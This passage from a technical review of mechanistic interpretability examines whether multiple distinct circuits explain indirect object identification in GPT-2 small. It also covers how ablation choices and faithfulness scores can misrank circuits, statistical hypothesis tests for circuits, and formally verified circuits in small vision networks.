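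### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

They then repeated the IOI search 20 times, with and without the penalty.

| Search | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one circuit | Average edges per circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting points only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| With the overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |

Chen and colleagues take the small number of shared edges as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core, but counting only the edges found every time is a strict test. If each search had an 80% chance of finding a given edge, that edge would appear in all 20 circuits only about 1% of the time. The circuits also overlap more than random ones would. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as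 many as the real circuits cover.

The shared edges also do most of the work. The 11-edge core gets more than 90% of prompts right with everything else set to zero. By searching within it, the researchers found a circuit of only three edges that is right 86.7% of the time. The edges form a chain:

token embeddings → first MLP layer → value input of head 10.7 → output

Removing any one of the three edges in this chain from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to between 31% and 32%, and removing all three gives 31.2%. Guessing between two names would give 50%, so the damaged model favours the wrong name. The drop after the second removal is hard to explain, because removing one edge already stops any signal that travels along the whole chain. The further damage must come through other routes that use the same edges.

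The three edges together seem much harder to replace. When the researchers banned all three from the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges. They conclude that these edges seem essential only when IOI is treated as one task.

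But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in one half (as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to") and always the second name in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed on either half by using the order of the names, without detecting that one of them occurs twice. So accurate circuits for the two halves don't show that the model can do the whole task without the core.

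### Other methods and models

Chen and colleagues also found variation with three other discovery methods. They ran ACDC with a fixed threshold and changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer. With resampling, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 appeared in every circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) has no random element, but its circuits changed when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts. These circuits also performed poorly on IOI, so their disagreement is less informative.

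The results with Edge Pruning suggest that how much circuits vary depends on what they have to reproduce. The lowest Jaccard index between two IOI circuits was 0.34 when training rewarded a match with the model's whole output distribution, and 0.064 when it rewarded only the right answer. The researchers think the stricter objective retains edges that affect the general output but not the task. Even if it does, an explanation of the model's behaviour arguably should include those edges.

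In Pythia-160M, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits found by 20 searches with the penalty had 39 edges in common, compared with 50 edges without it. These circuits averaged about 2,200 edges and were right only 80% of the time.

### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Their proof works like this:

1. Describe each edge by its effect on the model's logits for every test prompt. Assume that these effects add up, so a circuit's total effect is the sum over its edges.
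2. Divide the space of possible totals into small cells. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same outputs.
3. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any one circuit. If a cell contains more circuits than this, two of them must have little overlap.
4. Assume that the full model prefers its top answer by a margin of at least γ. If a circuit changes every logit by less than γ/2, its top answer stays the same.

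Suppose the model's top two logits are 5 and 3. If each of a circuit's logits is within 0.9 of the model's, the top answer gets at least 4.1 and every other answer gets at most 3.9, so the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It leaves out layer normalisation and treats the model as linear around its normal state. A linear approximation is reasonable for small changes, but these circuits remove about 96% of the edges. The proof also shows only that two circuits in the same cell agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model depends on a separate assumption that every pruned circuit stays close to the model's logits, which is much of what the proof was supposed to establish.

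The counting argument also fails for a test set of ordinary size. The proof counts one edge per attention head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than 2^156 possible circuits. Its bound on the number of cells at least doubles with every prompt, so the condition in step 2 can't hold with 156 or more prompts. The experiments must have used several hundred, since they report accuracies of 99.9%. The argument shows how different circuits could give the same answers, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has such circuits for IOI.

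### Backups that act only after damage

Researchers already knew that language models contain redundancy. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit take over when other heads stop working. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described the same kind of self-repair more generally: after the ablation of an important layer, a later one compensates. They illustrate it with a toy model in which a component x normally equals the input u, and the output is

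y = x + f

Here f is 0 when x = u, and f is u otherwise. If u is 3, the intact model has x = 3 and f = 0, so y = 3. Setting x to 0 changes f to 3, so y is still 3. Ablating x would show no effect, although x normally supplies the whole output.

The test gives the same result if f always equals −x. Then y is 0 with or without x, because f cancels x. Ablation alone can't distinguish a component that has a backup from one whose signal another component cancels.

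Chen and colleagues say their finding is different because a backup is mostly idle until something breaks, whereas they believe their circuits are all active whenever the model runs normally. Their own results give reason to doubt this. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the other circuit were an independent route, the model should still do fairly well, but its accuracy falls to 46.2%. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit instead lowers accuracy to 45.8%.

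Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or each circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The three-edge core supports the first explanation, because removing only those three edges breaks the full model, and the search couldn't find a good IOI circuit without them. The circuits may therefore be one common core with different additions, which would make them less distinct than their 4.1% overlap suggests.

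### Whether the model uses these circuits

The test is also lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if it gives some unrelated word a far higher probability than both. A mask search can therefore find a circuit that passes by using a solution that the full model never uses.

The three-edge circuit is probably an example. In the published IOI circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which attends to the correct answer, "Mary", and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit, no signal reaches the head's query or key, so the head should attend equally to every word so far. If each occurrence of a name lowers that name's logit by 1, the logit for "John" falls by 2 and the logit for "Mary" falls by 1, which leaves "Mary" with the higher logit.

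A three-edge circuit is usually right, possibly because it solves the task by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect in the full model. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit, so the results don't depend on a search method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on logic gates. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

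One study ran every circuit in a network without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

The same network has so many readings because a neuron's activation can take many values, and the researcher has to choose which of them count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. Either cut-off can fit the network's output if the researcher interprets the later neurons accordingly.

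Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

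The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

These counts overstate how many of the explanations are different. For instance, adding one harmless edge to a working circuit produces another circuit in the count. Chen and colleagues also point out that these circuits are made of neurons in simple networks, unlike the heads and layers of a transformer. Still, the study shows that a perfect score on the usual tests doesn't identify a unique explanation, even when the search is exhaustive.

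More demanding tests can sometimes separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of an OR gate whose two input nodes, A and B, both copy an input X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output, and choosing the smallest doesn't settle between {A} and {B}. But if X is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 while circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Forcing B instead rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. In a large model, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the candidates.

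### Random networks and random circuits

The *Dead Salmons* paper is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain. The paper proposes a similar check for interpretability, which is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights and see whether the real network gives a better result.

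Its experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For grammatical categories, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies. A method can therefore look successful when compared with guessing, even if it reveals little about what the network learned in training.

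The paper did not run this check on circuits. Méloux and colleagues did find several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Because those networks performed the task, the result shows that multiple explanations can exist without training, but not that a search will find a circuit for a behaviour the network lacks.

A stronger control for *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would be to run its search on a randomised GPT-2 small, which can't do IOI. If the search still found circuits with nearly perfect accuracy, finding two in the trained model would mean little. Chen and colleagues don't include this control. The search could well succeed on a random network, since the earlier masks turned random networks into image classifiers.

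*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used random circuits as a baseline. It ran gradient-based searches for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 4%, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and this difference in size alone keeps the index low for many pairs.

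Mahale also labelled each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Pairs of circuits of the same size received different labels 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but its location depends heavily on the settings. The circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so circuits with little overlap are not always interchangeable. Chen and colleagues' circuits had similar accuracy because training required it.

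### Benchmarks with one reference circuit

Chen and colleagues argue that each circuit is meaningful and causally relevant, but is only one of many that can support the behaviour. They don't think this invalidates circuit discovery. Their main evidence of relevance is that the model fails without the circuit. However, training explicitly rewarded this failure, and removing the three core edges alone could cause it. The evidence is therefore much better for the core than for the hundreds of edges that vary between circuits.

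The existence of several circuits that explain the same behaviour is a serious problem for benchmarks that compare edges with a single reference circuit. If the 1,158-edge circuit were the reference, a method that found the 1,289-edge one would score 0.04, against 0.02 for random edges, even though both circuits answer every prompt correctly. Low agreement with a circuit found by hand is therefore weak evidence that a method has failed. The main scores in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark avoid this problem by comparing outputs instead of edges, but they can't show which of several successful circuits the model relies on.

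A reference circuit is more useful when designers built the mechanism into the model, as in Tracr and InterpBench, because a method that returns other edges has then missed the intended mechanism, even if its circuit gives the same answers. For ordinary models, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence. A benchmark could similarly accept any circuit that also predicts the effects of changing signals inside the model.

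## When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually use faithfulness to guide the search for a circuit, judge the result, and choose between circuits that explain the same behaviour. But the score depends on how the experimenter switches off the rest of the model. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues reported that when two circuits are the same size, the score can also be higher for the one that reproduces the model's answers less well.

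### Choices in an ablation experiment

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the removed signals
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to remove signals from a clean run or restore them in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

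The experimenter also has to choose how to measure the output. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested published circuits, starting with the one for indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues had measured that circuit's faithfulness at 87% by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with averages. This method leaves every connection between two kept heads working, including ones that the published circuit lacks. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which tests the circuit as published, the median score rose well above 100%. Using signals from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

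The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives an average of (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave a substantially higher score on the real data. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average describes few of the prompts well.

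The choice of replacement had its largest effect on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit often named the right sport with mean ablation, but was right 0% of the time with resampling. Resampling takes the replacement signals from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and they push the model towards that sport. Averages carry no information about the athlete, so when the whole model is mean-ablated, it is right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing.

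Miller and colleagues' clearest example of how the ablation partly determines the task is one of the tiny transformers compiled from known programs. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries each letter's position to an attention head. The positions are the same for every string, so resampling the edge preserves this information, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

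This also explains why ACDC with resampling did poorly on these transformers. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits as the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling, ACDC and edge-based versions of two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

Researchers who know what a circuit should have to compute can sometimes choose the ablation accordingly, but this often doesn't settle whether to use mean ablation or resampling. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues use resampling. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation but would prefer a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result. They found this test much harder to satisfy in early experiments.

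### Misranking

Changing the ablation would matter less if the better of two circuits always got the higher score. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of exactly the same size. Call the circuits B, for better, and W, for worse. The score misranks the pair if

agreement(B) > agreement(W), but faithfulness(W) > faithfulness(B)

Geng and colleagues measured agreement as they did when comparing discovery methods, by the percentage of the circuit's answers on new prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. For agreement, they always used resampling, with signals from three other prompts for each of the 100 test prompts. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's negative KL divergence from the full model on a separate set of 100 prompts, using resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn.

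They first made the circuits by removing random components from a reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it, without using a discovery method. They swapped either a single component or between 5% and 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level. They used the same 14 tasks as in the earlier comparison.

With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks with published circuits, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Zero ablation was usually much worse. On Greater-Than, it raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than picking a circuit from each pair at random. In those misranked pairs, the better-scoring circuit's agreement was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

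Most of these pairs should be easy to rank. Average agreement on IOI fell from 99% after one swap to 48% after swapping three quarters of the edges, which means many pairs contain one circuit that works and one that doesn't. Circuits from a single discovery method tend to be closer in quality, so they are harder to rank, but ranking them wrongly also matters less.

### Circuits from real methods

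Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from repeated runs of each of four discovery methods. The table covers the four tasks with published circuits. Each cell gives the percentage of circuit pairs that the score misranked, followed by the average loss of agreement in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
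| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

On the InterpBench tasks, the rates with resampling ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for the learned mask, and the average losses were all below 0.4 points.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure made little difference on the four published tasks. Across all four methods, with resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probability.

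Most losses under resampling were small. The median was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. On three of the four tasks, agreement is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. At least a quarter of the misranked pairs differed by one answer or less.

Differences this small may well be noise. Suppose two circuits differ on ten answers, and one matches the model on six and the other on four. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time, so a new set of prompts could easily put the other circuit ahead. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for these comparisons, so the score may have ranked some of the pairs in the resampling column correctly while the test prompts ranked them wrongly. The 435 pairs for a typical task and method also come from only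 30 circuits, so they are far from independent.

Other errors are too consistent to be noise. With mean ablation on IOI, all 30 ACDC circuits scored better than the published circuit, although their agreement averaged 94.7%, compared with 99.0% for the published circuit. With resampling, none of the 30 scored better than the published circuit.

### Whether the chosen circuit is really worse

A circuit can't produce answers until the experimenter decides what to do with the rest of the model, and agreement is measured with the rest resampled. When a zero-ablation score conflicts with agreement, the two may be measuring different tasks, as Miller and colleagues would predict. The mean and zero columns therefore show that changing the ablation changes which circuit looks better, but they don't by themselves show that resampling is right.

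The resampling column avoids this problem but still compares two ways of measuring the output. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Same answer as the model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.69 |
| Circuit B | 0.49 | 0.51 | No | 0.007 |

Circuit A is better on agreement, but circuit B is far better on KL divergence. Both results are correct. Circuit B reproduces the model's uncertainty almost exactly but slightly favors the other answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can differ in this way, but they still call the circuit with lower agreement worse. Circuit B may be better for explaining the model's probabilities.

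GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on IOI that a circuit can agree with it on almost every input and still reproduce few of those mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measured agreement on the mistakes alone and found that one IOI circuit reproduced only 14.2% of them.

The InterpBench models allow a check that depends less on the choice of measure, because their designers built in the mechanism. With resampling, an edited circuit with lower agreement scored above the known one in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and its agreement was never lower by 5 points or more. With zero ablation, this happened in 539 comparisons, and in 364 of them agreement was at least 5 points lower. A researcher who chose circuits by their zero-ablation scores would therefore often replace parts of the real mechanism with random edges. These results are good evidence against using zero ablation to choose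 between circuits in these models, and fairly reassuring about resampling.

### Restoring some of the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces signals from outside the circuit, but the kept components still use the replacements as input. Suppose a kept component switches on when its inputs add up to at least 5. In the full model it gets 4 from inside the circuit and 2 from outside, so it is on. If ablation reduces the outside part to 0.5, the total is 4.5 and the component switches off. The circuit's score then falls because of a combination of inputs the component may never receive in normal use.

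The test of this explanation used 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods' circuits. The two circuits in each pair had to differ by at least 0.5 points of agreement, and the average gap was 3.36 points. The score also had to misrank each pair on both the validation prompts and the test prompts. Half the pairs came from the published tasks and half from InterpBench. The original ablation was resampling for 50 pairs, mean ablation for 25 and zero ablation for 25.

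For each pair, the search for a repair worked like this:

1. Take the connections missing from either circuit and group them by the node that receives them.
2. Choose 80% of the groups at random. Wherever a circuit lacks one of those connections, supply the signal it carries when the full model runs on the same prompt.
3. Check whether the better circuit now gets the higher score on the validation prompts. Try ten random choices.
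4. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within a successful set when there is one.
5. Test every successful choice on the test prompts, without changing it.

At least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. Restoring 80% of the groups was enough in 92 cases, and restoring 5% was enough in 60. In those 60 cases, the first successful choice typically restored 17 connections, all into a single node.

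Geng and colleagues conclude that context distortion contributes to these errors. Their experiment shows that a few outside signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but it lacks the controls needed to show that unnatural signals caused the original error. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case and counted a case as a success if the order of the two scores changed. If restoring signals reversed correctly ranked pairs just as often, the result would show that rankings are fragile, not that natural signals make them more accurate. They didn't run this comparison, and they note that they had no matched random controls. The repairs did carry over to new prompts, so they probably didn't just fit the validation set.

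The restored signals also carry information about the answer. If circuit W contains an important edge that circuit B lacks, the procedure can supply B with that edge's normal signal. B may then overtake W because it has received a missing part rather than because its surroundings have become more natural. The example of the component that switches off is ambiguous in the same way. If the component needs the 2 from outside, whatever supplies that 2 arguably belongs in the circuit, and the low score is correct. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods test whether the sources of such signals belong in the circuit.

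*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives some evidence that missing parts are the larger problem, at least for the model's mistakes on IOI. The researchers tried optimal ablation, which replaces each component outside the circuit with a constant and trains all the constants together so that the circuit's output matches the model's as closely as possible. Large gaps in agreement remained. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and token position that the circuit had left out raised agreement on the model's mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%. These results don't rule out context distortion, because the constants in optimal ablation can't vary from prompt to prompt as natural signals do.

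The results still support a narrower version of Geng and colleagues' argument. A small advantage in faithfulness is poor evidence that one circuit is better than another, and a ranking under one ablation may not hold under another. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments measured only behaviour, so the results don't show that the score usually leads researchers to the wrong mechanism.

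### Statistical tests for a single circuit

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret on its own, because nobody knows how high it should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
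- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should have no statistical relationship to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To set a standard, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in performance. They repeated this at least 1,000 times. A circuit fails if it contains an edge that clearly doesn't matter more than 90% of these irrelevant ones.

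They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models. Of those four, the induction and Docstring circuits come from small attention-only models, and the other two come from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
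| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction because they perform identically to their models. The main results list Docstring as passing the minimality test, but the appendix lists it as failing and reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than the irrelevant ones.

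None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three on 10% or fewer.

Minimality is also a matter of degree. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either less faithful.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes unless the data show a clear departure from the ideal, so almost any circuit would pass a test that used very little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real departure. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 text sequences.

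Two easier tests compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

Even random circuits this large are easy to beat, because they are likely to leave out some of the edges a task needs. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit has a 90% chance of including each one, it will include all of them only about 0.003% of the time. Random circuits of the same size as the candidate are even easier to beat. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size. Every one of the 75 ranked above all of its random counterparts, although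 some of the 75 gave the right answer on fewer than half of the prompts.

The other easy test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of edges. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but Docstring failed when they came from the whole model.

The necessity results also depend on the ablation method. With resampling, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes the damage hard to interpret. With zero ablation, this no longer happened, but the circuits stood out less from random circuits as the random circuits got larger. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

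## Circuits with mathematical guarantees

The tests described so far run a circuit on a finite sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes could still fail on an untested input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit stays close to the model on every input in a continuous region. The certificates of Anani and colleagues instead concern edits to the set of images that the search starts from.

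A one-input model shows how sampling can mislead:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x) + 3 · max(0, x − 1)

Suppose a circuit keeps only the first term. At x = 1, the model and the circuit both output 2. At x = 1.1, the model outputs 2.5 and the circuit outputs 2.2. If the circuit is allowed to differ from the model by at most 0.2, it passes a test at x = 1 but fails over the region from 0.9 to 1.1.

### Two kinds of robustness

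Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees. Both start from a few sample images and a region around each one containing every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. Both also limit the gap between the circuit's output and the model's to a tolerance δ.

A circuit is input-robust if the gap stays within δ for every image z in the region:

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

Everything outside the circuit has a constant value, which was zero in the experiments.

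Patching robustness keeps the circuit's input fixed and varies the replacement signals. The circuit runs on a sample image x, while the components outside it take the values they would have if the model were running on z. The circuit is patching-robust if, for every z in the region,

|circuit(x, with outside signals from z) − model(x)| ≤ δ

The researchers use α,β-CROWN, a leading neural network verifier, to prove these statements. A verifier takes one network, a region of inputs and an unwanted condition on the output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces that condition. α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on how much the outputs can vary. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

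Both guarantees compare the model with the circuit, so the researchers join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the condition to rule out is a gap larger than δ between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit receives x and the model receives z, and extra connections copy the signals of components outside the circuit from the model into the circuit. A version with three branches checks both guarantees at once.

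### Four kinds of minimality

A small circuit is easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six components that combines its components' outputs by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂
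- v₆ always outputs 0

The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it also outputs x₂ for every combination of inputs.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
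| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of those five components changes the output. The table uses all six components because removing v₆ doesn't change the output.

A locally minimal circuit can therefore be five times larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues also describe a family of networks in which the excess has no limit. The output is

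x + (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₘ − qₘ)

where every p and q equals x for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any single term changes the output, but x alone gives the right answer. With 50 pairs, the locally minimal circuit has 101 terms and the smallest has one.

### What greedy removal can promise

The basic search starts with the full model and visits each component once, usually from the output back towards the input. It removes a component if the circuit still passes the check without it. ACDC works in much the same way, but uses a measurement on sampled prompts instead of a proof.

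A single pass guarantees very little in general. The circuit is quasi-minimal at some point during the pass, but later removals can make a component unnecessary after the search has decided to keep it. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. For a network with 72 components, one pass takes 72 checks and repeated passes take up to 2,628. A binary search takes only about seven. It removes the first half of an ordered list of components, then adjusts the cut-off until removing one more component breaks the circuit. The result is quasi-minimal but may contain many unnecessary components.

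In the XOR example, greedy removal always ends with v₁ to v₅, regardless of the order it uses or how often it repeats. It can't reach v₁ alone because every sequence of removals that leads to it passes through circuits that fail.

This can't happen if the check is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit S, and let c be a component of the final circuit that is not in S. When the search tested c, the working circuit without c still contained all of S. By monotonicity, that circuit would have passed the check, so the search would have removed c.

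Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR example, since v₁ alone is faithful but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that checking both kinds of robustness together is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies replacement signals must include the region of test inputs, and any values that components can take separately in the replacement region must also be able to occur together.

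The second condition is very strong. In an ordinary network, the first hidden layer determines the second, so the first layer's values on one image can't normally occur alongside the second layer's values on another. A network whose components include both layers therefore fails the condition unless the second layer is constant across the region. The check may still be monotonic in such a network, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

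### Finding the smallest circuit

A monotonic check also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit without trying every possible one. The method uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full model's behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set.

Suppose a model needs component a and either b or c. Its basic blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}. The smallest collections with a member from each blocking set are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are the smallest faithful circuits.

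The algorithm looks for blocking sets among single components, then pairs, then larger groups. After each round, a solver finds the smallest collection that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. If that collection passes the check, it is the smallest faithful circuit. Otherwise, the smallest faithful circuit is at least as large as the collection.

The researchers tried this on a handwritten-digit network with 34 neurons in layers of 13, 11 and 10 (one table in the paper gives the total as 31). They used 50 images, one at a time, and groups of up to three neurons. There are 6,579 such groups, so the method can need thousands of proofs per image. Some circuits from a single greedy pass were as small as the lower bound, and none was smaller. The theory predicts this result for a monotonic check, but the result doesn't prove that the check was monotonic.

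### How often sampled circuits fail

The main experiments used four small vision networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), one everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues chose three test images on which the model did well. In the classification tasks, all three came from the same class. They then ran one greedy pass that checked only those three images and another that required a proof of input robustness.

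| Network | Components | Size, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, verified circuit | Time, verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a third of a second each, but between 53% and 91% of them failed.

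The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage. Greedy removal tends to continue until the gap nearly reaches the tolerance. If the tolerance is 2 and the gap on the three images is 1.95, a tiny change to a pixel can push it to 2.05, which counts as a failure. The table doesn't show whether the gaps were much larger than that. Sampling might have passed far more often, with little downside, if the search had used a stricter tolerance or tested many altered copies of each image, but the researchers didn't try either.

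The failure rate also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In the table, the classifiers' circuits only had to match the logit of the correct class. When the researchers instead required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed.

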